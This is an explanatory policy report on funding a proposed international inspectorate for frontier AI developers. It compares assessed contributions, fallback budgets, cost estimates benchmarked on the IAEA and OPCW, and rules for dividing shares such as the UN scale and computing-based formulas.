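# How to fund an international body that inspects AI developers

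## What would an international inspection body for AI do, and where could its money come from?

An international inspection body for artificial intelligence (AI) would have the right to examine AI developers, their models or their data centres, and to report what it finds. It would mainly inspect frontier developers, the companies and state laboratories that build the most capable AI systems. No such body exists as of December 2026. More than 20 political leaders have asked governments to explore something similar, and some of the companies it would inspect have spoken in favour of international oversight. However, few proposals specify who would pay.

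An international inspection body for AI is harder to fund than a weather organisation or a postal union, because the obvious funders have the most to lose from a critical report. They are the frontier developers, which are rich, and the states that host them, which are among those with the most money to give.

### What inspectors would look at

The most familiar kind of inspection is testing a model before its release. Testers try to get the model to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or look for signs that it evades human control, and then write up the results. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already do this, but they rely on voluntary agreements with the laboratories, as Gabriel Accascina, a former UN Development Programme official, pointed out in a July 2026 opinion piece. Their tests also provide assurance to only two of the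 193 UN member states. An international inspection body would have the right to test models and would do so on behalf of all its members.

Inspectors could also examine the training run, the long computation that produces a model, to check how large the run was and whether it matched what the developer had declared. That would probably require access to data centres, the buildings full of specialised chips where training happens. The usual comparison is with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate created in 1957, whose inspectors work inside the facilities that handle nuclear material. Finally, inspectors could review the developer's safety procedures: who can shut a model down, what tests it must pass, and how quickly staff report an incident and to whom.

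Accascina surveyed the UN's work on AI and found no multilateral body with technical staff who could examine a laboratory's work, and no arrangement for evaluating training runs. Nothing governments agreed to in the following months changed that.

### Why the findings would anger people

If inspectors reported that an American model had crossed a line that members had agreed to treat as dangerous, the US government would come under pressure to hold back a product in a field where it leads and wants to keep leading. A similar report on a Chinese model would put the Chinese government in the same position. *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024), which Justin Curl wrote as a law student at Harvard, argues that any decision that seems to shift the balance of power towards the United States or China will probably upset the other. It gives the example of the World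 Health Organization (WHO), which some observers thought was slow to declare the coronavirus an emergency because it feared losing China's voluntary contributions. Nobody has proved that this was the motive, but an inspection body would be tempted to protect its funding in this way every time it wrote a report.

Developers have more ordinary reasons to be annoyed by inspections. A bad finding can delay a release, and inspectors who see enough to judge a model also see information useful to competitors. Accascina thinks developers would cooperate anyway, because a certificate from a multilateral body would earn them trust outside Washington and London and spare them a patchwork of national rules. This argument has some merit, since they already submit to voluntary tests. But a certificate only benefits a developer if the inspection goes well, so the body needs funding that will continue even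 after a bad finding.

### Where matters stand in December 2026

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026. It is the closest that governments have come to asking for an inspection body. The signatories want companies to accept independent evaluation and mandatory testing before deployment. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. It would be hard to verify much without inspection, though the two are not quite the same. The text contains nothing about how the institution would be funded.

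The first list had 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, with Finland's president and prime minister both signing. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the next day that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not on the list. The United States and China host most frontier development, and Stubb wants both to join. He would prefer a new institution like the IAEA within the UN, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), but he left the form open to avoid losing governments that distrust the UN. The call is not binding and, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted,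 creates no agency or testing regime.

Two days later the UN Security Council discussed AI. Dario Amodei, who runs the developer Anthropic, asked it for evaluation and verification systems that would let states see what frontier models can do and check that others keep their commitments, as reported in ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration* (2026). In May his competitor OpenAI had backed a global body led by the United States with China as a member, though this body would work on standards and information sharing, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). The governments disagreed more than the companies did. At the Council in September the American representative rejected global governance of AI, while China's called for limits and close cooperation, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии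 ИИ* (2026).

In November there were three further steps, and none of them produced an inspectorate.

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). The first signatories were six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). The developers promised to make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate their models and to build in ways to interrupt them. The signatories also agreed to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation (ABC Color, *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas*, 2026). The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or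 sanctions (Libnanews, *International security of the AI*, 2026). Two weeks later Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, and argued that access to markets should depend on accepting the principles (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*).

He was speaking by video to a summit that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown on 23 November. There the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risk "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The organisers had not aimed at a treaty or binding rules, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December. The summit did appeal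 for money, but Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) describes the purpose as building AI capacity in the Global South, which is different from inspecting developers.

Then a committee of the UN General Assembly voted on a Russian draft about the governance of civilian AI. It passed by 79 votes to 57 with 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the European Union, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), though CNews gives 42 abstentions. The draft goes to the full Assembly in December. It would not create an inspectorate either, but the vote is relevant to how one might be funded. A majority can pass a resolution that rich states oppose, and this costs those states nothing, but if the same majority could pass a budget, they would be billed for much of it.

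Outside the UN, Britain plans to raise AI during its G20 presidency in 2027, China has promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, has drafted treaty text.

Curl suspects that political feasibility is a bigger obstacle than funding for a body that enforces standards, because a powerful country can set standards with a few allies and has little reason to defer to anyone else. No funding rule will persuade the United States or China to join, but one can make joining less alarming to them and can determine whether the body survives its first dispute with either.

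### Three sources of money

An international organisation pays for its core work from a regular budget, a spending plan that its members approve every year or every two years. The money traditionally comes from assessed contributions, which are payments that members owe under the organisation's rules. A table called the scale of assessments sets the percentage of the regular budget that each member owes. Curl argues that assessed contributions provide stability but are hard to secure, because governments dislike recurring expenses outside their direct control.

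The body could instead rely on voluntary contributions, which states, companies or foundations choose to give and may stop giving. A contribution is earmarked if the donor restricts it to a particular purpose. According to Curl, voluntary contributions make up over 75 per cent of the WHO's annual budget and made up 95 per cent of the International Organization for Migration's in 2024. Governments can also bypass a shared budget and fund national institutes that test models at home and share results. When Curl wrote, Britain's institute had £100 million and its American counterpart $10 million. With national institutes, governments don't have to agree on how much each should pay, but each government decides how closely its own companies are examined.

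The remaining source is the developers, who could pay either an inspection fee or a levy. A fee would be a charge for a developer's own inspection, while a levy would be a compulsory charge on a whole class of companies, set by a formula and not tied to any one inspection. The worry with both is capture, where an overseer serves the interests of those it oversees, though it is easier to see how a fee would lead to capture than how a levy would. Curl estimates that fees could raise about $10 million a year, based on audits at roughly $200,000 each for the approximately 45 companies that had the means to build their own large models. That is at most a fifth of what he thinks a standards-enforcing body would cost, so fees at that level could only supplement other funding.

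Curl's test for the funding mix is that the organisation should be able to perform its core functions if every voluntary contribution disappeared. This seems right for an inspection body, and it rules out the WHO's pattern. It does not settle whether the dependable part should come from states or from a levy.

### A budget year in four steps

Even assessed contributions are less automatic than they sound. Take an invented inspection body that spent $80 million this year. Country A has 25 per cent of the scale of assessments, country B has 20 per cent, and smaller members share the rest. The next year's money arrives like this:

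1. The secretariat, which is the organisation's permanent staff, proposes a budget. It wants $100 million, because there are more data centres to visit.
2. The members approve the proposal, amend it or turn it down, under whatever voting rule the founding agreement lays down.
3. The secretariat bills each member for its percentage: $25 million for A, $20 million for B.
4. The members pay.

If B were angry about the inspection body's report on B's largest developer and wanted to harm the body, it could do so in two places.

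If the voting rule lets B block the budget at step 2, there is no approved total for the percentages to apply to. Nobody gets a bill, and the secretariat has no authority to spend, even if A and all the others would gladly pay. The body therefore needs a fallback budget, a rule that sets what it may spend when members have not approved a new budget. In bargaining theory, this is the reversion point, the outcome if talks fail.

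If B lets the budget pass but withholds its contribution at step 4, the body still has the authority to spend but is short $20 million. It spends a little over $8 million a month, so the shortfall equals about ten weeks of work. B is now in arrears, meaning that its assessed contribution is due and unpaid. The body needs cash, which it can draw for a while from a working capital fund, a reserve that pays bills while contributions are late. It also needs a penalty that makes B prefer to pay.

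The remedies don't substitute for each other. A fallback budget authorizes the secretariat to spend, but it doesn't supply the money that B still hasn't sent. A full reserve doesn't help if the secretariat lacks the authority to go on spending. And a penalty for arrears doesn't affect a member that blocked the budget, because that member hasn't been billed and so owes nothing.

### The combined design in outline

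The combined design uses fixed national shares, a fallback budget, and a budget veto, which lets a single member stop a new budget. The veto can be a written rule or arise in practice because members must decide by consensus.

The case for giving states a veto over the budget is that a large payer may refuse to join if others can vote to raise its bill. On its own, the veto would be a disaster, because some of those states may want to cripple the inspectors. A fallback budget lets the body survive a veto. Suppose the fallback equals the previous year's spending of $80 million. When B vetoes the $100 million, the body carries on with that amount, and because the shares are already fixed, the secretariat can bill A $20 million and B $16 million without another negotiation. The veto saves B $4 million and stops the expansion, but the body stays open and B still has to contribute.

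This depends on how the body handles arrears and how large the fallback budget is. B can still refuse to pay the $16 million, so arrears need separate rules. A fallback much lower than the previous budget would again let members use the veto to threaten deep cuts, while one equal to the full previous budget would give members who like the existing level little reason to agree to anything new.

The three parts come from separate proposals and precedents. For example, Curl recommends assessed contributions with penalties for non-payment, but proposes neither a fallback budget nor a veto. Evidence about each part therefore comes mostly from organisations that do other work. An organisation with steady costs can run on last year's budget for some time, but whether AI inspectors could do so depends on how fast the cost of inspection rises.

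## How much would inspection cost, and how fast would the cost rise?

An international inspection body could probably start work on less than $100 million a year, a modest sum for the governments that would share it. But one estimate has the cost of testing the newest models at least tripling every year until late 2025, and a budget that members approve two years ahead can't keep up with growth that fast.

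### What existing inspectorates spend

Curl looked at the budgets of 20 international organisations, which ranged from $10 million a year for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to $3 billion for the International Space Station. He sorted the organisations into six groups by function and estimated what an AI organisation with each function might cost. His lowest estimate was $5 million to $50 million a year, for building scientific consensus. He estimated $50 million to $500 million each for political coordination and standards enforcement, $100 million to $1 billion for crisis response, and $1 billion to $10 billion each for joint research and for sharing AI's benefits with poorer countries.

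An inspection body belongs with standards enforcement. The range won't help a finance ministry much, because its top is ten times its bottom, and Curl calls existing organisations imperfect proxies. He points out that only a few countries build nuclear weapons, while many companies, research groups and governments develop AI, so there are more actors to check. If the body covered only the most capable models, it would deal with about 40 companies. Inspection costs also scale differently, which Curl doesn't discuss. A camera in a reactor hall costs much the same to run whatever the reactor's size, but a test of an AI model costs more when the model is larger or reasons for longer.

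Inspection is only part of the IAEA's work. *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allocates €171.4 million a year to nuclear verification, or 39 per cent of the operational budget. It also lists about €51 million of unfunded verification needs for 2026, which brings the full requirement to €223.7 million. That total still excludes some of the help that governments give in kind. According to the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), the regular budget pays for inspections, but the development of new methods and instruments depends heavily on outside contributions. A budget for a new inspectorate based only on the €171.4 million figure would therefore leave out some of the costs.

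For 2023, the IAEA reported 848 staff working on safeguards, its term for this verification work, with €162 million from the regular budget and €28 million in extra contributions. Nuclear Engineering International reported that IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field that year and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities. The €190 million total works out to at most about €63,000 per activity, or €13,500 per day in the field. The daily figure is high because most of the staff's time goes on analysis, laboratory work and preparation.

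The number of inspectors among the 848 is less certain. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* puts it at 350, while Carlson and Tilemann (2026) write of "some 800", which is probably everyone in the department. New inspectors take a six-month course, and only 11 people finished it in the year to June 2025, according to IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). An inspectorate that suddenly received more money might therefore be unable to spend it quickly.

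The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is smaller. Its budget decision (OPCW, 2025) allows it to spend €82.9 million in 2026 and €82.0 million in 2027, of which €33.2 million and €34.2 million are for verification. The decision provides for 210 inspections under the treaty's article on the chemical industry in 2026 and 241 in 2027. It doesn't set the number of inspectors, and records only that members expect there to be enough. Dividing the 2026 verification budget by 210 gives €158,000 per inspection, which is too high because that budget also covers inspections connected with chemical weapons themselves.

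The nuclear test-ban organisation in Vienna is a poorer guide to the cost of inspection, because its treaty has not entered into force and it can't yet carry out on-site inspections.

### What makes AI inspection expensive

Pay is the largest cost at the IAEA, where salaries and benefits make up 74 per cent of the operational budget. If the safeguards department spends the same share on pay, its 2023 figures imply about €140,000 per employee. An AI inspectorate would need people who can find out what a frontier model can do, and frontier developers want to hire the same people. It could pay less than the developers, since some people will accept less for public work, but it could hardly recruit them at IAEA pay levels.

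The body would also pay for computing power. Developers usually charge by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long, and a model that reasons at length before answering can use many tokens on one question. For comparison, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, spends $30 million a year on computing for all its research, according to Curl.

Security would also add to the cost. An unreleased model is worth stealing, and no developer would willingly let it run in an ordinary office, so the inspectors would need guarded rooms, isolated machines and staff with security clearance. Nuclear inspectors also need expensive specialised equipment. The IAEA's safeguards department has about 55,600 items of it, which cost over €259 million. The department expects that from the late 2020s it will need more money to replace them than members have historically contributed.

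The workload depends on how many data centres and models the body covers. A nuclear reactor can run for decades with modest changes, but a developer may release several models in a year, and inspectors can't assume that their findings about one model apply to the next.

### An illustrative budget

The previous section used an invented body that spends $80 million a year. Suppose that it covers ten frontier developers, each with three models a year that need a full test, and makes 40 visits to data centres. The money might go like this:

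| Item | Assumptions | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Two people for a year per model (60), plus 20 who design new tests, at $400,000 each | $32 million |
| Computing for tests | 30 models at $500,000 each | $15 million |
| Data-centre visits | 10 inspectors at $200,000 each, plus $50,000 per visit for travel and equipment | $4 million |
| Secure facilities | Two sites at $5 million each | $10 million |
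| Legal, security and administrative staff | 50 people at $200,000 each | $10 million |
| Everything else | Offices, members' meetings, translation, ordinary IT, insurance | $9 million |
| **Total** | **140 staff** | **$80 million** |

Several of these numbers are guesses, especially the two people per model and the cost of a secure site, but others have some support. The technical staff cost nearly three times the IAEA's average because the body would have to compete with developers to hire them. One inspector for every four visits is close to the IAEA's ratio of safeguards staff to verification activities. The full cost of a visit, $100,000, lies between the rough figures for nuclear and chemical inspections.

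The $500,000 for computing would pay for 100 test runs at $5,000 each. One research team spent $5,000 to evaluate how GPT-4 handled long texts, according to *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025). A thorough inspection might need far fewer or far more than 100 runs at that price.

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the rest alone.

| Assumption | Low | High | Resulting total |
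|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per model | $50,000 | $5 million | $67 million to $215 million |
| Models tested per year | 15 | 60 | $61 million to $119 million |
| Cost of a technical employee | $250,000 | $800,000 | $68 million to $112 million |
| Yearly cost of a secure site | $2 million | $15 million | $74 million to $100 million |
| Data-centre visits per year | 20 | 200 | $78 million to $96 million |

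The estimated total varies most with the cost of computing per model, but only because that cost is so uncertain. Doubling the computing per model would add $15 million, while doubling the cost of technical staff would add $32 million. Doubling the number of models would add the most, $39 million, because every extra model needs people as well as computing.

Even the high figure of $5 million might pay for only a limited number of tests. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, according to Gundlach and colleagues. At that price, $5 million would cover fewer than 1,700 tasks. The founding agreement could instead require developers to supply the computing for free, which would remove most of this cost, but inspectors would then be working on machines owned by the company they were inspecting.

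### How fast the cost of testing has risen

Gundlach and colleagues found that running a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, on whichever model had the best score at the time became roughly 3 to 18 times as expensive each year. They used GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (software engineering). To calculate the costs, they multiplied the number of tokens each model used, as recorded by the research organisation Epoch AI, by the lowest token prices on offer. They took most of these prices from archived copies of the comparison site Artificial Analysis for April 2024 to November 2025.

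Over the same period, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. These findings are compatible. In the paper's example, computing becomes ten times cheaper, but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computing, so the bill for the best model still rises tenfold.

The 3-to-18 range is wide and based on little data. Few models set a new record in those 19 months, and the paper's frontier samples contain seven models for GPQA-Diamond and five for each of the other benchmarks. The price data also end in November 2025, so the trend may have changed since.

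An inspection budget will probably rise more slowly than this, because computing is only part of it. In the illustrative budget, computing accounts for $15 million of the $80 million total. If computing costs tripled in a year and nothing else changed, the total would rise by 38 per cent to $110 million, which would still alarm the members.

The inspectors would also test models weaker than the world's best. Across all the models in the study, including weaker ones, the average cost of running SWE-bench Verified stayed roughly constant, although a few models cost thousands of dollars to test. If members have agreed that a certain ability is dangerous, the inspectors can also end a test early, once a model has clearly shown that ability.

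Capping the spending per test would save more, but it would make the results less accurate. When Gundlach and colleagues looked only at models that cost less than a set amount to run, progress on the science questions had levelled off, while mathematics and software scores kept improving at a similar pace whatever the limit. A capped test might therefore measure a model's programming ability fairly but underestimate how well it could answer science questions for a user with more money. This is a problem for inspectors because, of the three subjects, science is probably the closest to a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons.

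Inspectors can also choose where to concentrate their effort. The IAEA directs more effort at the shortest routes from a country's nuclear activities to a weapon. It has applied a more standardised version of this method to 45 states, and in almost all of them the expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell. An AI inspectorate could likewise test a model fully if it is much more capable than its predecessor, and only briefly if it is a minor update.

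But the study could also understate the cost of inspection. It leaves out newer tests in which models work through very long texts or act as agents, carrying out many steps on their own, and the paper describes these as "becoming prohibitively expensive". Inspectors would run a test like this to find out whether a model can conduct a cyberattack. The study also counts the cost of only a single run, whereas Epoch AI ran benchmarks 8 to 16 times for many of the models. Inspectors whose report could delay a release would also want to repeat their tests.

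On balance, a body planning its budget should allow for anything from no growth to a threefold annual rise in the computing cost of each test. Eighteenfold growth could not last long, because developers also test their own models and would face the same bills.

The other costs should rise more like those of existing organisations. The IAEA's budget method gave a price increase of 3.8 per cent for each of 2026 and 2027. Its members left that increase out of the 2026 budget, and the draft for 2027 leaves it out again, as the G-77 (2026), a group of developing countries, pointed out to the budget committee in May. At the same session, the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026) warned that safeguards will probably need more money, because the amount of nuclear material and the number of facilities keep growing.

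### Setting a budget two years ahead

The IAEA and the OPCW budget two years at a time, so they work from old forecasts. The IAEA based its 3.8 per cent figure on an inflation forecast from October 2024, which will be more than three years old when the budget period ends in December 2027. An error in that forecast is an inconvenience for an organisation whose main expense is salaries.

Suppose that the members of the invented body approve two years of spending at once and allow 4 per cent a year for rising prices. They start from $80 million, so the second year's budget is $86.5 million. Suppose also that everything except computing does rise by 4 per cent, from $65 million to $70.3 million. That leaves $16.2 million for computing in the second year. How many models it pays for depends on the price of a test:

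| Yearly change in computing cost per model | Second-year cost of testing all 30 models and running the body | Models that the approved budget could test |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $85 million | 30 |
| 1.5 times | $104 million | 14 |
| 3 times | $205 million | 3 |
| 18 times | $4.9 billion | 0 |

In practice, the secretariat would shorten the tests, drop the less capable models or dismiss some people to pay for computing, rather than test three models and leave its staff idle. But in the threefold case, a budget that looked generous when members approved it would not cover the planned work two years later.

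One remedy is to reopen the second year's budget. Under the OPCW's decision, the 2027 figure is preliminary and will be reassessed in 2026, and the IAEA also updates its budget between the two years. This would help AI inspectors only if members agreed to pay more, and every reopening would give a hostile member another chance to refuse.

Alternatively, the members could approve a formula that keeps computing separate from the rest of the budget and lets it rise with the measured cost of running an agreed set of tests on the newest models. They would surely want a ceiling. If the computing budget could at most double each year, it could grow from $15 million to $60 million in two years, bringing the whole budget to about $130 million. If the cost per model had tripled each year, the $60 million would pay for full tests of only 13 of the 30 models.

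## How would each country's fixed share be set?

An AI inspection body would probably do best to use the UN's scale of assessments, adjusted for the countries that join. The scale already exists, is based mostly on national income, and caps each country's share at 22 per cent. Charging states for their AI computing power would leave the United States paying most of the budget and give governments a reason to understate the figures that inspectors rely on, though it would seem fairer at first because much of the inspection work comes from that computing power.

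### How the UN arrives at a percentage

The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) sets every member's percentage of the UN regular budget for 2025 to 2027, "broadly according to capacity to pay". Take an invented country, C, which has a national income of $100 billion and foreign debts of $40 billion. Its income per head, after the adjustment for debt, is half the world average. The calculation has four steps:

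1. The UN takes C's gross national income in dollars, normally at market exchange rates, and averages it over several years. It does the whole calculation once with a three-year average and once with a six-year average, then takes the midpoint of the results. Suppose that both averages are $100 billion.
2. It subtracts an eighth of C's foreign debt, on the assumption that countries take about eight years to repay. That leaves $95 billion. High-income countries don't get this reduction.
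3. It gives C a discount for low income, equal to 80 per cent of the gap between C's income per head and the world average. The gap is 50 per cent, so the discount is 40 per cent, and C's income now counts as $57 billion. Countries above the average make up the difference.
4. It turns the adjusted incomes into percentages and applies the limits. Every member pays at least 0.001 per cent, the least developed countries pay at most 0.01 per cent, and nobody pays more than 22 per cent. Other members cover whatever the ceiling saves the largest payer.

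The United States pays 22 per cent and is the only member at the ceiling. China pays 20.004 per cent. Japan is third at 6.93 per cent, followed by Germany at 5.692 per cent.

The averages make the scale slow to respond, but a country's share can still change a lot over a decade. China's share was 12.005 per cent for 2019 to 2021 and 15.254 per cent for 2022 to 2024. The American share stayed at 22 per cent because the ceiling holds it there however the American economy performs.

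An inspection body would almost certainly start with fewer members than the UN, so it would have to adjust these numbers. The usual method is to divide each member's UN percentage by the members' combined percentage. If every UN member except the United States joined, China's share would rise to 25.6 per cent, unless the body kept the 22 per cent ceiling. If China stayed out too, Japan would pay the most, at 11.9 per cent, and Germany's share would rise to 9.8 per cent. The founding agreement should say whether the ceiling applies before or after this adjustment, because finance ministries will want to know the largest share they could owe.

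A state could also pay without joining. The UN charges the Holy See and Palestine, which are not members, for the activities they take part in, based on a notional percentage set for each state. An inspection body could use a similar rule for a country that let inspectors in but didn't want to join.

### Equal shares and contribution classes

The simplest alternative is for every country to pay the same amount. If all 193 UN members split a $200 million budget equally, each would owe about $1.04 million. The United States would pay $43 million less than under the UN scale. Tuvalu, which pays the UN minimum, would owe more than 500 times the $2,000 it would pay under that scale. Equal shares could work for a small club of similar countries, but they would drive most poor states out of a worldwide body.

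Contribution classes are a compromise between equal shares and a formula. Each class corresponds to a number of units, and each member picks a class. The organisation divides the money it needs from members by the total number of units to get the price of a unit. Members of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) choose freely among classes that run from one-sixteenth of a unit to 40 units or more. For 2026 and 2027, they hold just under 356 units at 318,000 Swiss francs each, so the smallest class costs about 20,000 francs a year and the 40-unit class costs 12.7 million.

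The Universal Postal Union, or UPU, allows less freedom. Its members must consider the UN scale when they choose. A member that pays more than its economic capacity by that scale may drop at most two units between congresses. The UPU invites a member that pays too little to add at least two units, and charges it a higher price per unit if it declines. The difference is about 7 per cent in 2026.

This pressure is gentle, and the gap it is meant to close is large. In 2026 the United States has 62 of the UPU's 864.1 units (7.2 per cent) and China has 42 (4.9 per cent), compared with shares of 22 and 20 per cent at the UN. If no other country's units changed, the United States would need about 226 units to match its UN percentage, which would take about 330 years at two more units every four years.

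Free choice also lets members shift costs onto each other. Between 1999 and 2022 the number of contribution units at the UPU fell by about 10 per cent, from 908.5 to 819.3, while the price of a unit rose by 23 per cent. The total that the UPU billed grew by only 11 per cent, so roughly half of the price rise came from members reducing their units. If a member of an inspection body disliked a report, it could legally reduce its contribution in the same way, by moving to a lower class at the next opportunity.

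### The World AI Cooperation Organization's finance clause

The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has promoted, already plans to use postal classes. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to set it up. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

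Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, writes that under Article 9 of the agreement, the organisation's council will set members' annual contributions. All members sit on the council. The scale will follow their classes in the Universal Postal Union (UPU), and the council may also consider their level of development and capacity to pay. The organisation can also earn money from cooperative projects and accept contributions from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals. The council must approve these contributions, and they must not distort the organisation's purposes.

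The organisation that Magliveras describes is supposed to match supply with demand among its members, help them build AI capacity, coordinate technical standards and encourage open-source development. Magliveras does not list inspection among its functions, so money from companies is less of a danger to it than it would be to inspectors.

Magliveras finds it unclear why the founders chose the postal model. One effect, at least, is easy to calculate. He names Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Kenya and Serbia among the signatories. If those five and China were the only members, their shares would be:

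| Member | UPU units in 2026 | Share using UPU units | Share using UN percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 42 | 49% | 84% |
| Russia | 20 | 23% | 9% |
| Brazil | 10 | 12% | 6% |
| South Africa | 10 | 12% | 1% |
| Kenya | 3 | 3% | 0.2% |
| Serbia | 1 | 1% | 0.2% |

The postal classes would cut China's share from 84 to 49 per cent and raise South Africa's more than tenfold, but it is unclear whether they were chosen for that reason. China may want to avoid appearing to own the organisation, or it may have liked a system in which members choose their own class. The council could also ease the burden on poorer members. The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, so China could initially pay for nearly everything under any scale. If Kenya and Serbia were the only other members, China would hold 42 of 46 units, or 91 per cent.

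### Shares that follow activity

Some organisations set contributions by the activity they deal with rather than by national income. The International Maritime Organization goes mainly by the tonnage of each member's merchant fleet, and the World Trade Organization by each member's share of international trade. Curl recommends this approach for AI because members that benefit more would pay more. His example is a joint research organisation that would charge each member according to how many of the organisation's researchers came from that country. At CERN, the European physics laboratory, Italians make up 16.1 per cent of personnel and Germans 9.3 per cent, so under this formula Italy would pay more than Germany despite its smaller economy. Curl adds that the formula would need a cap on each member's contribution, and that votes need not depend on payments.

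Under the maritime formula, Liberia is one of the largest contributors to the International Maritime Organization, though it pays only 0.001 per cent of the UN budget, because shipowners from all over the world register their vessels there. This does Liberia little harm, since it earns fees from the registrations. But any formula for AI would need a rule for data centres that an American company owns and another country hosts. If the host pays, a Gulf state could owe a large sum for computing that Americans control, whereas if the owner's country pays, the United States would owe even more than it would for the data centres on its own territory.

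Curl's argument from benefit also fits inspection less well than it fits shipping or trade. A country with a large fleet benefits from the safe sea lanes it helps pay for. A country with many frontier developers is subject to most of the intrusion, while every country shares the protection. A more natural argument is that these countries should pay because they create the need for inspection.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that the OPCW enforces, has a rule of this kind. Under Articles IV and V, a state that has chemical weapons or factories for making them pays to destroy them. It also pays for international inspectors to verify the destruction, unless the OPCW's Executive Council decides otherwise. Members share the OPCW's other costs on the UN scale, adjusted for differences in membership between the two organizations.

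That rule suits a job with a known size and an end. Possessors declared their stockpiles, so everyone could estimate how much work there would be, and the United States destroyed the last declared one in 2023. The amount of AI testing depends much more on the inspectors' judgment. In the previous section's illustrative budget, each additional model costs about $1.3 million to test. If the host country had to pay that, it could object to every extra test as an attempt to run up its bill, and inspectors who wanted to avoid the argument would test less. A narrower rule might work, in which the host pays only for things that don't vary with the inspectors' decisions, such as a secure room at each large data centre. The host could then recover the money from its companies through a levy.

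The IAEA limits what poorer members pay for safeguards, an arrangement diplomats call "shielding". Each member has one share for safeguards and another for the rest of the regular budget, which follows the UN scale. Poorer members pay a lower share for safeguards than for the rest of the budget, and richer members cover the difference. The argument for shielding was that many developing countries had little nuclear material to inspect and had joined mostly for help with medicine, farming and power.

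Most countries have no frontier developer either, so poorer members of an AI inspection body would surely ask for something similar. A discount would hardly matter to the very poorest. At its UN rate of 0.037 percent, Kenya would owe only $74,000 of a $200 million budget. Large middle-income countries would benefit more. India would owe $2.2 million and Brazil $2.8 million. If both paid half, the other members would have to cover another $2.5 million, which seems a small amount for keeping two such countries in.

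### Dividing $200 million

The hypothetical body from the previous section would need $205 million in its second year if the computing cost of each test tripled annually. Suppose every UN member joins and the body's members approve $200 million. The table below divides that money by the UN scale, equally between the United States and China, and by each country's share of AI computing power.

| | UN scale | Equal halves | Computing power |
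|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $44 million | $100 million | $150 million |
| China | $40 million | $100 million | $30 million |
| All other members | $116 million | $0 | $20 million |

The last column uses an estimate from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, April 2025), which found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in its dataset of AI supercomputers and China had about 15 per cent. The bills in this column are rough because the dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing power, and companies have built many more supercomputers since.

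The UN scale is the fairest of the three in terms of ability to pay, but it seems hard to justify if the countries that cause the work should fund it. Countries other than the United States and China would pay 58 per cent of the cost of inspecting developers that are mostly in those two. Japan would owe $13.9 million and Germany $11.4 million. They might consider that good value, since the alternative is to rely on American and Chinese assurances, but their parliaments would probably question the expense.

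Splitting the budget equally between the United States and China has some diplomatic appeal, because neither would be the junior partner. However, China hosts much less of the computing, so it would be subsidising the inspection of American companies. The other 191 countries would pay nothing, so they would find it hard to insist on a say. Many of them would also suspect, with reason, that inspectors funded by only two governments won't report anything that embarrasses both.

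A country's computing power is the best guide to how much inspection work it creates, at least for visits to data centres. It is a weaker guide to the work of testing models, because a country's share of the world's chips is not the same as its share of new frontier models.

The three methods differ most in how much they depend on one payer. If the United States stopped paying, the body would lose funding for about 11 weeks of work on the UN scale, 26 weeks with equal halves, and 39 weeks on the computing formula. No reserve of a plausible size could cover a 39-week loss for long, whatever the penalties for unpaid shares.

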